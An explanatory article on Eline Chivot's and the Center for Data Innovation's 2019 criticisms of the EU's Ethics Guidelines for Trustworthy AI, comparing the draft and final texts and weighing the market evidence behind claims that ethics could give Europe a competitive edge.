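# Eline Chivot's responses to the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, 2018–2019

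## The EU guidelines and Chivot's replies to them

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a voluntary code for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). A group of 52 experts wrote them for the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, which had appointed the group in 2018. The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. Eline Chivot, then a senior policy analyst in Brussels at the Center for Data Innovation (the Center), a think tank with its headquarters in Washington, criticised both versions. In 2019 Chivot argued, alone and with colleagues, that the guidelines were vague, that they were too negative about AI, and that Europe was wrong to expect a market advantage from ethics. The objection about market advantage also applies to the Commission's whole approach to AI, which predates the guidelines.

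### The Commission's strategy

In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of the EU's governments meet, asked the European Commission for a European approach to AI. The governments wanted urgency as well as a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a strategy with three aims: to raise the EU's technological and industrial capacity and spread the use of AI through the economy; to prepare for the social and economic changes that AI would bring, above all in education and work; and to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The ethics guidelines belong to the third aim.

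The Commission acknowledged in the strategy that Europe lagged behind. Private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Only one in five small and medium-sized enterprises was highly digitised. Chivot cited nearly the same figure in December 2019 to criticise EU policy. She and the Commission agreed that Europe was behind but disagreed about the remedy.

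Part of the Commission's remedy was to spend far more on AI research and development. It estimated that public and private spending in the EU was €4 to €5 billion in 2017. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published on 7 December 2018, set a target of at least €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020, rising to €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's own research programme was to supply €1.5 billion of the first sum, 70 per cent more than in the preceding period, and national governments and companies would have to provide most of the rest. The plan also encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy, or an AI component in a broader one, by mid-2019.

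The other part of the remedy was ethics. In its April strategy, the Commission described the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as a major step towards trust, which people and companies would need in the long term. It also claimed that the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge". In its December plan, it wanted ethics guidelines that Europe could use to set global standards and become "a world leader in ethical, trusted AI".

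In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the High-Level Expert Group on AI argued that an ethical approach would lead users to trust AI and adopt it more widely, resulting in "responsible competitiveness". The group added that Europe could spread its ethical approach abroad only if it was already competitive. Chivot and the group were closer on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests, but Chivot doubted that trust would lead to economic gains.

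There was a more mundane commercial reason for writing guidelines at EU level. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer at KU Leuven who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Denmark, Finland, the UK and Germany had already begun similar exercises, as had a number of international bodies. A company selling across the single market could not easily tell which set of principles to follow. This reason holds whether or not ethics wins customers, since one code is cheaper to follow than several.

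### The expert group and its mandate

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group) in June 2018 and asked it to write two documents. The first was a set of ethics guidelines for practitioners, meaning anyone who develops or deploys AI systems. The second was a report of policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states.

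The 52 members came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent were women. They included academics in philosophy, law, computer science and engineering, and people from consumer organisations, other campaigning groups, trade unions and industry. Google, IBM and SAP had representatives, according to Meyer's report for the business magazine *Fortune*, *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race* (2019). So did DigitalEurope, a trade association for the digital technology industry and a former employer of Chivot. Its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was co-rapporteur for the guidelines' assessment list, according to DigitalEurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

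Industry therefore contributed to the text that Chivot found too hard on AI. Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate and member of the group, complained that it had too many industry representatives and had sidelined the possible harms of AI as a result.

The group had six months for the draft and three more for the final version, and it met nine times in person. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the web page for the consultation on the draft, gives 1 February 2019 as the closing date and lists over 500 comments. The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Smuha reports that nobody did, although according to a note on the first page, members did not necessarily agree with every statement. A text that 52 people with such different interests must all accept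 within nine months tends towards general wording. That may account for some of the vagueness to which Chivot objected, though it does not make the wording any easier for a company to apply.

The guidelines had no legal force because expert groups cannot make binding rules. The group's members wrote in the draft that it was not an official Commission document and was not meant to replace or deter regulation. The Commission welcomed the final version in a formal communication on the day it came out, which gave it political support but did not make it binding.

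The guidelines were voluntary but might not stay that way. In its February 2019 response to the draft, the Center warned of "backdoor regulation" if authorities penalised companies that declined to sign up. In June 2019 the expert group, in its second report, urged the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha describes this as translating the guidelines' requirements into binding law. The Commission proposed such a law, the AI Act, in 2021.

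### From principles to a checklist

The guidelines have three chapters, which run from the abstract to the concrete. The final version defines their central term, "trustworthy AI", as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers a system's social setting as well as its engineering, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm by accident.

The first chapter draws four principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these the second chapter derives seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a summary of the final text, explains them roughly as follows:

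- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan;
- privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, checks the quality of data and controls access to it;
- transparency: it is possible to trace how the system works, people get explanations suited to them, and they know that they are dealing with an AI system;
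- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, is accessible to people with disabilities, and has had input from those it affects;
- societal and environmental well-being: developers and operators consider the effects on society, the environment and future generations;
- accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

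The third chapter turns each requirement into questions for organisations to ask themselves. In the draft, the questions under accountability included who was answerable if things went wrong and whether the organisation had an ethical review board for AI. Smuha saw this practical guidance as the main advance on earlier codes, because voluntary principles without instructions could easily become an exercise in public relations.

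The group had hoped to try the questions on a few real cases before publishing them but ran out of time. Instead, it invited organisations to test the published questions between 26 June and 1 December 2019, through a survey, interviews and an online forum. A revised checklist followed in July 2020. So when Chivot commented on the draft and final guidelines, there was no systematic evidence yet of what the checklist would cost a company or what it would improve.

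The draft had the same three-part design, but it listed five principles, including "beneficence" (doing good), and ten requirements. It also treated legality and ethics as a single component of trustworthiness. Several of Chivot's objections concern passages that appear only in the draft.

### Chivot and the Center

Chivot joined the Center to lead its Brussels office, according to Chivot and Castro's *Center for Data Innovation Welcomes Eline Chivot to Lead Brussels Office*. Chivot had previously been a policy analyst on defence, security and economic policy at the Hague Center for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, and had then managed DigitalEurope's relations with representatives of the technology industry, according to the European Leadership Network's short biography, *Eline Chivot*. After leaving the Center, Chivot became an adviser to the centre-right European People's Party and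 later a policy analyst at the Commission, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Eline Chivot* records.

The Center is an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that Meyer described in *Fortune* as a prominent lobbying group for the American technology industry. The Center had run a European programme from Brussels since November 2015 (New, 2015, *Center for Data Innovation Launches European Policy Program*). In its response to the draft guidelines, *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Center describes itself as a nonprofit research institute that promotes policies "designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". It mentions its affiliation with ITIF but names no funders of either body. The stated mission shows that the Center favours data-driven innovation,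 so a reader may reasonably want to check its factual claims against their sources.

The Center already held some of the positions Chivot argued in 2019. In March 2018 it had published a report on the GDPR, with its then senior policy analyst, Nick Wallace, as lead author. Wallace warned in the announcement by ITIF (2018) that Europe would end up with "second-tier status" in an economy that runs on algorithms unless the EU amended the law. Chivot's calls for GDPR reform the next year continue that argument, so it is hard to tell how much of it is Chivot's own. It is safer to attribute the views in each text to the people who signed it.

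### The replies of 2019

Chivot's known replies all date from 2019, though the earliest answer documents from 2018. The first was the Center's response to the draft (the February submission). ITIF posted a notice of it on 1 February, the day the consultation closed. The Center wrote it in its own name and listed two contacts, Chivot and Daniel Castro, who was the Center's director and a vice president of ITIF. The web version, Chivot and Castro's *Recommendations to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI*, includes biographies of both. The submission is the longest of the replies to the guidelines and the only one that goes through the draft section by section. It opens with some approval of the expert group's breadth and the guidelines' non-binding status.

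Four days later, the news channel Euronews published Chivot and Castro's opinion article *The EU's "softball" approach to Artificial Intelligence will lose to China's "hardball"* (2019). It mainly criticises a report by the Commission's in-house research centre, which Chivot and Castro read as dismissing the need for Europe to win the race for AI. The article mentions the draft guidelines only briefly, as an example of the EU dwelling on risk while China invests.

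Chivot alone signed the statement on the final guidelines, *Relying on Competitive Advantage of AI Ethics is a Losing Strategy*, which is milder in places than the February submission. Chivot welcomed the guidelines as an alternative to the EU's habit of regulating first and asking questions later, and listed several improvements on the draft, then returned to the claim in the title. *Fortune* quoted the statement on 8 April, the day the guidelines came out. The article also quoted Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice president for digital matters, who took the other side on market advantage and called ethical AI "a win-win proposition".

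In May, Chivot turned to data protection. Chivot and Castro (2019) set out the Center's case for reforming the GDPR in a report, *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive*. They repeated the case in an article for an association of privacy professionals. According to ITIF's (2019) summary, they argued that the GDPR limits the collection and use of data, restricts automated decisions, and raises the costs and risks of compliance. Chivot discussed the law's shortcomings again in the *Financial Times* in June (ITIF, 2019).

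When the expert group's policy recommendations appeared in late June, Chivot alone issued another statement, *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics* (2019). Chivot approved of much in the recommendations, including regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms can test new products) and larger public data sets, but objected to the proposal that the Commission consider making trustworthiness assessments compulsory for some private-sector systems. Chivot thought such assessments should be voluntary and should give the companies that carry them out some protection from liability.

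In the August report, Castro, Michael McLaughlin and Chivot compared statistics for China, the EU and the United States. They found that the United States was ahead, China was gaining quickly and Europe was falling behind, according to a notice of 19 August, ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* (2019). In October, in ITIF's *German Recommendations for AI Regulation Will Have a Chilling Effect* (2019), Chivot discussed proposals from Germany's Data Ethics Commission and warned that more rules on top of the GDPR would put businesses off AI. In the last text in the series, quoted by ITIF (2019) on 5 December, she told the EU news site Euractiv: "Ethical discussions shouldn't sidetrack us from the competitiveness discussion."

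| Date (2019) | Subject | Author | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The draft guidelines | Center for Data Innovation, with Castro and Chivot as contacts | Consultation response |
| 5 February | European and Chinese AI policy | Chivot and Castro | Opinion article in Euronews |
| April | The final guidelines | Chivot | Press statement |
| 13 May | The GDPR and AI | Chivot and Castro | Report |
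| June | The expert group's policy recommendations | Chivot | Press statement |
| August | China, the EU and the United States compared | Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot | Report |
| December | Ethics and competitiveness | Chivot, in a quotation from ITIF | Remark to Euractiv |

Strictly speaking, only the February submission and the April statement are replies to the guidelines. The other texts matter because they contain most of the figures behind the claim that Europe was putting its effort in the wrong place. Castro's *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* (2019), published by Euronews on 7 August, is on the same theme, but Castro signed it alone, so it is not evidence of what Chivot thought.

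## Objections to the wording of the draft, and what the final version changed

The February submission opens with five problems that the Center for Data Innovation saw in the draft guidelines:

1. The draft has a negative tone towards AI.
2. The expert group overlooked that Europe must lead in adopting AI if it wants to influence AI ethics worldwide.
3. The group was wrong to suggest that a European system of AI ethics would set European products apart and win them a larger share of the world market.
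4. The group presented AI as a technology that forces ethical trade-offs, when AI can also make behaviour more ethical.
5. Principles such as transparency and explainability would limit the development of AI.

Only the first objection is mainly about wording. The second is partly a complaint about the group's mandate. The Center objected that the draft rarely mentions research spending, training or regulatory reform, but those were subjects for the group's second report. The third depends on market evidence, and the last two depend on how AI compares with human decision-makers.

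The rest of the submission contains dozens of smaller objections to particular phrases. Readers can check most of them by comparing the two documents. Some are based on a misreading, and others identify real gaps.

### "Must not" and the charge of negativity

The Center's leading example of negative tone is a passage on democracy. In its submission, the Center said the High-Level Expert Group on AI had suggested, without evidence, that AI systems "interfere with democratic processes" and reduce the variety of values and ways of life. The group wrote that AI systems "must not interfere with democratic processes" or undermine that variety. The Center's quotation left out the words "must not". The passage is a prohibition, which needs no evidence that anyone is currently breaking it. The Center later repeated the charge more strongly, claiming that the group "asserts" that AI systems destabilise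 democratic processes and societies, but the passage on democracy does not assert this.

The Center also objected to the passage on human dignity, in which the group wrote that people should receive the respect due to them as individuals, "rather than merely as data subjects". The passage does not mention businesses, but the Center took it as an accusation that AI businesses treat people merely as data subjects, and defended the businesses. The passage on individual freedom mentions businesses only to protect the freedom to run one. It also calls for governments and other organisations to secure equal opportunities, and the Center inferred from this that the group thought companies using AI were more likely to discriminate.

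The Center could be defended on the grounds that people seldom forbid what never happens, and that a long run of prohibitions leaves an impression even if each one is unobjectionable. That is a fair point about emphasis, but the complaint in the submission was that the group had made unfounded allegations.

The Center had a better case about what the draft lacked. The group wrote that AI systems "hold potential" to improve public services. The Center unfairly added the word "only" in front of the quotation, but it was right that governments were already using such systems. Under the principle of beneficence, the group listed good purposes that AI could serve, including cheaper public services and the UN's development goals, but named no system that served them. The Center wanted real examples from each industry, which is a reasonable request for a document meant for practitioners.

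Smuha reports that, among other respondents, some found the draft too negative about AI and some found it too optimistic, and that the expert group's own members were divided in much the same way. This suggests that the charge depends a good deal on what the reader expected. It does not show that the draft was balanced, since a text can draw complaints from both sides and still lean to one.

The group rewrote both disputed passages. In the final version, AI should help maintain democratic processes as well as not undermine them, which is somewhat more positive. The sentence on dignity became harsher and now contrasts treating people as moral subjects with treating them as objects to be sorted, scored and manipulated.

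### Undefined terms and impossible standards

The Center's objection to vagueness was better supported. The group wrote in the draft that those who develop or implement AI must be held to "high standards of accountability", but did not say what the standards were. It also called for a right to have an AI system's decisions put to "human-centric appeal, review and/or scrutiny". The "and/or" matters because an appeal can overturn a decision, while scrutiny may be no more than a second look. The group did not specify who would hear an appeal or which decisions could be appealed.

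The Center also asked what "indirect" meant in the right of consumers and users to decide whether to be subject to "direct or indirect AI decision making". Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan after glancing at a score that an algorithm produced. Counting this as an indirect decision would extend the right to a great many ordinary office decisions, but excluding it would let a company avoid the right by having a clerk make the final decision. A firm that wanted to comply could not tell from the draft which reading to adopt. The Center also asked how people could opt out of facial recognition when they have no interface through which to refuse. The draft did not explain this, and someone who walks past a camera is hardly a "consumer or user" of the system behind it.

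Other objections of this kind are weaker. The group told companies to comply with the GDPR and "other applicable regulation dealing with privacy", and the Center wanted the other regulations listed, in case the phrase covered future or foreign laws. But "applicable" already limits the phrase to laws that apply to the company, and a fixed list would soon be out of date. The Center also objected to the question "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" in the draft's checklist. It called "wrong" Manichean language and proposed asking who is accountable if things go right, which would be little help to people harmed by a system.

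The Center also argued that some of the principles set standards no organisation could meet. It objected mainly to "do no harm", which the group spelled out as "AI systems should not harm human beings". The Center said that an organisation that took this literally could never use AI to eliminate a job, even if workers as a whole ended up better off, or put driverless cars on the road, even if they caused far fewer injuries than human drivers.

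These are good counterexamples to the sentence as written. The group added that "at the very least" developers should not design systems that worsen existing harms or create new ones, but a driverless car that hits someone a human driver would have missed seems to fail that test too. The best reply is that the principle comes from medical ethics, as the group noted, where doctors weigh it against the good they can do and nobody takes it to rule out surgery. The group did acknowledge in the draft that its principles could conflict, especially where the interests of an individual and of society diverge, but it said there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs". Companies therefore had no guidance on when this absolute-sounding rule might have to give way.

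The Center made a similar objection to the demand that the benefits and burdens of AI "should be evenly distributed". It called this an aspiration that nobody could perfectly achieve and that nobody expects of processes run by humans. It also objected that the group wanted AI systems to achieve complete equality. It did not quote the group's definition of equality, which would have best supported this objection: equal treatment of everyone "regardless of whether they are in a similar situation". Taken literally, that definition would prevent a hospital's software from moving the sicker patient to the front of the queue. The final guidelines refer instead to equal respect for the moral worth and dignity of all human beings, which allows different treatment for different needs.

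The final version also has a section on trade-offs because, according to Smuha, several respondents had asked what to do when principles conflict. The group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded away, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the communication that accompanied the final guidelines, adds that a system that recommends an unsuitable book is far less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, and may need less strict supervision. This partly answers the Center's worry about impossible standards, but companies must still judge how dangerous their own products are by comparison.

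### Voluntary guidelines with "requirements"

The Center approved of the guidelines being voluntary but objected to language that suggested otherwise. The draft used the word "requirements" and recommended "formal" mechanisms, procedures and regulation. The Center thought such words implied consequences for companies that ignored the guidelines, and asked the group to avoid the word "requirements" altogether.

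The word "requirement" is less threatening in context than it sounds. In the guidelines, it means a condition that a system should meet if its maker wants to call it trustworthy, which no maker has to do. The group kept the word in the final version.

The Center had better grounds for suspicion about the endorsement mechanism. The group had announced in the draft that stakeholders would be able to "formally endorse and sign up to" the guidelines, but had not explained how this would work or what would happen to those who declined. This is why the Center used the phrase "backdoor regulation". The fear is plausible. If a public authority gave contracts only to signatories, for instance, the guidelines would bind any company that depended on public contracts, although no parliament had voted on them. The Center asked the group not to endorse any mechanism and to let the guidance "stand on its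 own merits".

The final text has no sign-up scheme and lets organisations choose whether to use the guidelines. But the issue was still open in April, when the digital rights organisation Access Now asked the Commission to clarify how organisations could endorse the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them. Access Now thought endorsement alone would be too weak, while the Center wanted no sign-up mechanism.

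### Autonomous weapons and long-term risks

The first chapter of the draft closes with a list of "critical concerns", and the Center wanted two of them removed. One was lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The Center argued that regional and national security lay outside the group's expertise and mandate. It added that policymakers in the early twentieth century had not confused the debate over the internal combustion engine with the one over tanks.

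The point about the mandate has some merit, since the guidelines were for organisations developing or deploying AI, and few of these decide a country's weapons policy. The Commission also planned separate ethical guidance for AI projects under the European Defence Fund. But some AI organisations make weapons, and an ethics code that left out the most lethal use of AI would have looked odd. The group kept the subject in the guidelines.

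The other was a section on longer-term concerns, such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task). The group had described the section as "highly controversial" among its members. The Center called the concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and quoted a robotics executive who compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, to the chance of someone accidentally building a space station from Lego. If the group insisted on including such risks, the Center wanted a matching section on long-term benefits.

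A quip from one executive is weak evidence for leaving a subject out. The Center's position is also somewhat at odds with other parts of its submission, which criticised the group for failing to distinguish narrow AI from AGI in its definition of AI, and observed that many companies aimed to build machine learning systems that could build other machine learning systems. This is one of the developments that worry people concerned about the long term.

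The group discussed this point more than any other. Smuha recalls that members argued about AGI and about artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them) until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but members disagreed on whether these two were such risks. The final version calls for regular reassessment in a short passage and puts the examples in a footnote.

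### The draft and the final version compared

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | The Center's objection, February 2019 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | One of five principles: "do good" | Too little on how organisations already use AI for good | No longer a principle |
| Nudging | Linked with risks to mental integrity | Undefined; could cover any recommendation | Link removed |
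| Explainability and accuracy | AI should be intelligible to people with different levels of expertise | May force companies to use less accurate models | Trade-off acknowledged |
| Covert AI | People should know when they are dealing with an AI system | Delete; it presupposes that AI is risky | Kept |
| Scoring of citizens | "Never" any systematic scoring by government | Too sweeping; schools and lenders score people too | Permissible only if clearly justified, proportionate and fair |
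| Autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Outside the group's mandate | Kept |
| Long-term concerns | Included, but marked as controversial | Leave out, or add long-term benefits | Kept in a short passage |
| "Requirements" | Ten | Avoid the word | Kept; now seven |

The Center's objection to the ban on scoring was stronger for school marks than for credit ratings. Credit ratings usually come from private firms, so a ban on scoring by government would not affect them, but the draft arguably did rule out marks in state schools. The final wording addresses the school example and still leaves room to object to a scheme like China's social credit system, which the Center also condemned.

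The Center's objection to disclosure of covert AI was weaker. People may want to know that they are talking to a machine, and telling them so need not imply that the machine is dangerous, just as a list of ingredients does not imply that a food is unsafe.

Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a comparison on a law firm's blog, found that the final version kept many of the draft's core elements in a more streamlined framework. The table fits that description, since the group softened or removed several passages the Center disliked but kept the basic design.

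In the April statement, Chivot listed several of these changes as improvements: the final version dropped the "poorly defined" principle of beneficence, no longer linked nudging to mental integrity, and acknowledged that greater explainability can reduce accuracy. Chivot also welcomed the group's admission that its principles were still abstract, and thought it "particularly important" that the document did not urge the Commission to regulate AI. This last compliment was premature, because advice on regulation belonged in the group's second report, due less than three months later.

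The praise for dropping the principle of beneficence is slightly surprising, because in February the Center had wanted more detail under it, and that part of the draft contained the most about the good AI could do. However, the final version ends with examples of beneficial opportunities alongside the concerns, which is close to what the Center had requested.

Apart from arguing that competing on ethics was a losing strategy, Chivot still had two complaints about the text. The first was that the group "incorrectly treats AI as inherently untrustworthy". The final wording does not support this, because the group wrote that a system in its overall context "may or may not engender trust", and setting conditions for trustworthiness implies that some systems can meet them. The second was that the group had no evidence for its claim that explicability is necessary for public trust. This is a fair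 reading of the document. In the draft, the group simply declared transparency "key to building and maintaining citizen's trust", and in the final version it said much the same about explicability.

The February submission may have changed the guidelines, but the table does not prove that it did, and Chivot did not claim the credit in April. The expert group met three more times after the consultation closed, so its members had time to read the submission. But the European Commission counted comments from 511 organisations, companies, individuals and others, and the group also heard from the member states and its own members. Several respondents had asked for guidance on trade-offs. Beneficence was among the most disputed subjects inside the group, and Smuha notes that the divisions were often not between industry and campaigners. Anyone who sends in dozens of objections to a draft will probably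 see a few of them match the final version. Stronger evidence of the submission's influence would be a member recalling that it changed their mind, or distinctive wording carried over from it.

### How others read the guidelines

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, also commented on the draft and was much more supportive. It praised the group for starting from fundamental rights, going beyond principles, and recognising that each context and field would need its own way of applying them. But it shared some of Chivot's doubts. It expected people to apply the principles differently, especially beneficence, since even companies in the same industry disagreed about which products benefit society. Its example was a news service that steers readers towards a wider range of sources. This may reduce polarisation, but it arguably interferes with readers'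 autonomy by nudging them towards articles they would not have chosen.

In response to such difficulties, the Center for Data Innovation wanted several of the checklist's questions refined or deleted, while the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted more questions, including whether people have an alternative that does not use AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology also thought that the group overemphasised transparency as a way to win public acceptance, which is close to Chivot's complaint about trust, but it wanted to keep transparency to help people appeal when a system gets something wrong. Chivot objected that the group treated AI as untrustworthy, whereas the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the group too confident, writing that truly trustworthy AI "remains hypothetical" in many applications.

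Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now was a member of the expert group and co-wrote Access Now's response to the final version with Daniel Leufer. *Laying down the law on AI* describes the guidelines as a useful start that "can only be a first step". Hidvegi and Leufer liked the grounding in human rights because it would make the later move to binding law more straightforward, a prospect that worried the Center. They objected that the guidelines name lawfulness as a component of trustworthy AI but don't develop it, and they asked for a full map of the existing laws that apply to AI. The Center had also wanted the relevant laws named, but its aim was to show companies the limits of their obligations, while Access Now wanted to find and fill gaps in the law.

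The harshest verdict came from another member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, who published an article in *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final version came out. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) endorsed the article's remarks about "ethical white-washing" and shared Metzinger's disappointment; the two had worked together on passages left out of the final text. Times Higher Education reported that Metzinger made a wider complaint to university leaders in Paris, arguing that companies hoping to profit from AI cultivated ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation.

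Metzinger and Chivot agreed only that the guidelines were vague, which Metzinger called deliberate in the *Tagesspiegel* article. Chivot thought vague wording was a danger to companies because they could not know what the guidelines might later commit them to. Metzinger thought it suited companies because they can promise to follow a vague rule without changing anything they do. Either can be right, depending on whether anyone enforces the rule.

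## Market figures and surveys: can ethics win customers, and does it slow adoption?

Chivot makes three claims against competing on ethics: that ethics will not win European companies a larger share of the AI market, that dwelling on ethics and risk slows the adoption of AI, and that Europe cannot shape the ethics of AI unless it leads in the technology. Each claim needs different evidence and could be true without the others. For example, if buyers are indifferent to ethics, guidelines bring no advantage but need not slow adoption.

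### The case for a market advantage

Ansip, the Commission vice president, reasoned that ethics would help people trust AI and so benefit from it more fully. Meyer quotes him as saying that Europe could then gain by being "a leader of human-centric AI that people can trust". This assumes that ethical rules raise trust and that buyers will prefer a product they trust to a cheaper or more capable one. Ansip gave no figures to support either assumption in the remarks Meyer reports.

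Andrea Renda, a member of the expert group who worked at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, made a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2019 report on the work of a CEPS task force. Renda (2019) saw a "huge gap in leadership" in the global governance of AI. In Renda's view, the United States and China were probably unwilling to fill it, and only a united EU was strong enough to do so. Renda thought Europe's best opportunity was AI that serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and expected this to make Europe more competitive too. But Renda conceded that many scholars and experts doubted Europe's ability either to set the rules or to compete.

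Renda's argument shows at most that a market niche is empty, not that customers will pay the companies that fill it. Some niches are empty because there is no demand.

In the June statement on the expert group's policy recommendations, Chivot said there was little empirical evidence that AI made outside Europe would be untrustworthy, that Europe had a unique ability to make more ethical AI, or that there was a significant market for AI sold as "ethical-by-design". Castro made a similar list of "three fallacies" in August, but replaced the claim about untrustworthy foreign AI with the idea that other countries take no interest in AI ethics.

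The demand for evidence of a market is the strongest of these objections. Even if foreign AI were just as trustworthy, European companies could profit from a reputation for ethics if buyers found it hard to judge trustworthiness for themselves. A used car with an inspection report can fetch more than an identical car without one. Europe's ability to make trustworthy AI wouldn't have to be unique either, as long as rivals found it expensive to match. But ethics gives companies no advantage unless buyers care about it, and the Commission had not shown that they did. The burden of proof was on the Commission because it was building a strategy on the claim.

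A good test would offer buyers equally good AI systems at various prices, with only some of the systems having passed an independent ethics assessment. Sales data could not have shown whether ethics wins customers in 2019, because the guidelines' checklist was still in its pilot phase and no established label existed. The lack of evidence gave reason to doubt Ansip's confidence, but it did not show that he was wrong.

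Chivot's April statement also overstated the choice between beating the competition on ethics and beating it "on value and accuracy", because the guidelines include accuracy under technical robustness. A hospital that picks the diagnostic system with the fewest errors is choosing on accuracy, which Chivot treats as quality and the expert group treats as part of trustworthy AI. The Commission also did not propose to rely on ethics alone, since its coordinated plan set the €20 billion investment target.

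### The figures of February 2019

Chivot and Castro put most of their market figures in the Euronews article on Europe's "softball" approach.

| Measure | Year | Europe | China or Asia | United States or North America | Source they name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global investment in AI start-ups | 2017 | Not given | China 48% | United States 38% | None |
| Companies that have adopted or are piloting AI | 2018 | France and Germany 49% | China 85% | Not given | Boston Consulting Group |
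| Private investment in AI | 2016 | €2.6–3.5 billion | Asia €7–11 billion | North America €13–20 billion | McKinsey Global Institute |
| AI start-ups | Not given | 769 | China 383 | Not given | "A recent analysis" |
| AI papers a year | 2007 to 2017 | About 10,000 to 17,000 | China about 6,000 to 15,000 | Not given | AI Index 2018 |

The private investment figures are close to those in the Commission's strategy, and currency conversion could explain the difference. Europe leads China in the last two rows, as Chivot and Castro acknowledged, though they stressed that China was catching up in papers.

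Some of the other figures overstate China's position. The Center's longer comparison of August 2019 shows that Chinese start-ups received more funding than American ones in 2017 but not in 2016 or 2018. In 2018 they received an estimated $5.4 billion, about half the American total. The figure of 85 per cent for Chinese companies combines the 32 per cent that had adopted AI with the 53 per cent that were only piloting it. Chivot and Castro also cited China's lead in AI patents over France, Germany and the UK combined, but the August report says that many Chinese patents are of poor quality. Only 4 per cent of Chinese patents had also been filed in another jurisdiction, compared with 32 per cent of American ones.

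Chivot and Castro were attacking a Commission report, the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its researchers did write that for the EU it was "not so much a question of winning or losing a race", and they described Europe's high legal standards, like its environmental standards, as an asset to build on. Chivot and Castro were less fair in suggesting that the researchers saw China as merely catching up. The researchers wrote that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called this ambitious but achievable. They also described Europe more favourably, writing that it had about a quarter of the world's key AI players and over 30 per cent of the AI papers in top journals, just behind the United States.

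The figures show that Europe was strong in research and weak in investment, but they can't show that ethics was the cause. The investment figures are for 2016 and 2017, and the Boston Consulting Group ran its survey in September and October 2018, before the draft guidelines came out in December. Chivot and Castro did not claim that the guidelines had caused the gap, only that Europe was paying attention to the wrong thing. A long-standing European caution might have produced both the guidelines and the low investment. But the three regions also differ in their capital markets, languages and home-grown internet companies, and comparing them cannot separate the effect of caution from the effects of those differences.

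### The comparison of August 2019

The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, by Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), is more systematic. It divides 100 points among six categories, each with several indicators worth two to five points. For most indicators, it splits the points among China, the United States and the EU in proportion to their figures. For example, China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 116 and the EU 92, so China got about half the points for that indicator. Where comparable data were lacking, the report ranks the regions and scores them three, two and one. Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot set the weights according to their own view of what matters most.

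| Category | Points available | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Development | 25 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 44.2 | 32.3 | 23.5 |

The EU scores higher than China in talent, research and development, but lower overall, mainly because of adoption and data. Both of those scores depend heavily on population. Adoption, for example, was measured as the share of companies using or piloting AI multiplied by the size of the workforce. When every indicator is adjusted for the number of workers, the EU comes second with 24.3 points and China third with 17.5, while the United States rises to 58.2. Totals matter for geopolitical weight, but the adjusted scores are more informative about whether European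 policy has held companies back. They give less cause for alarm about China and more about the United States.

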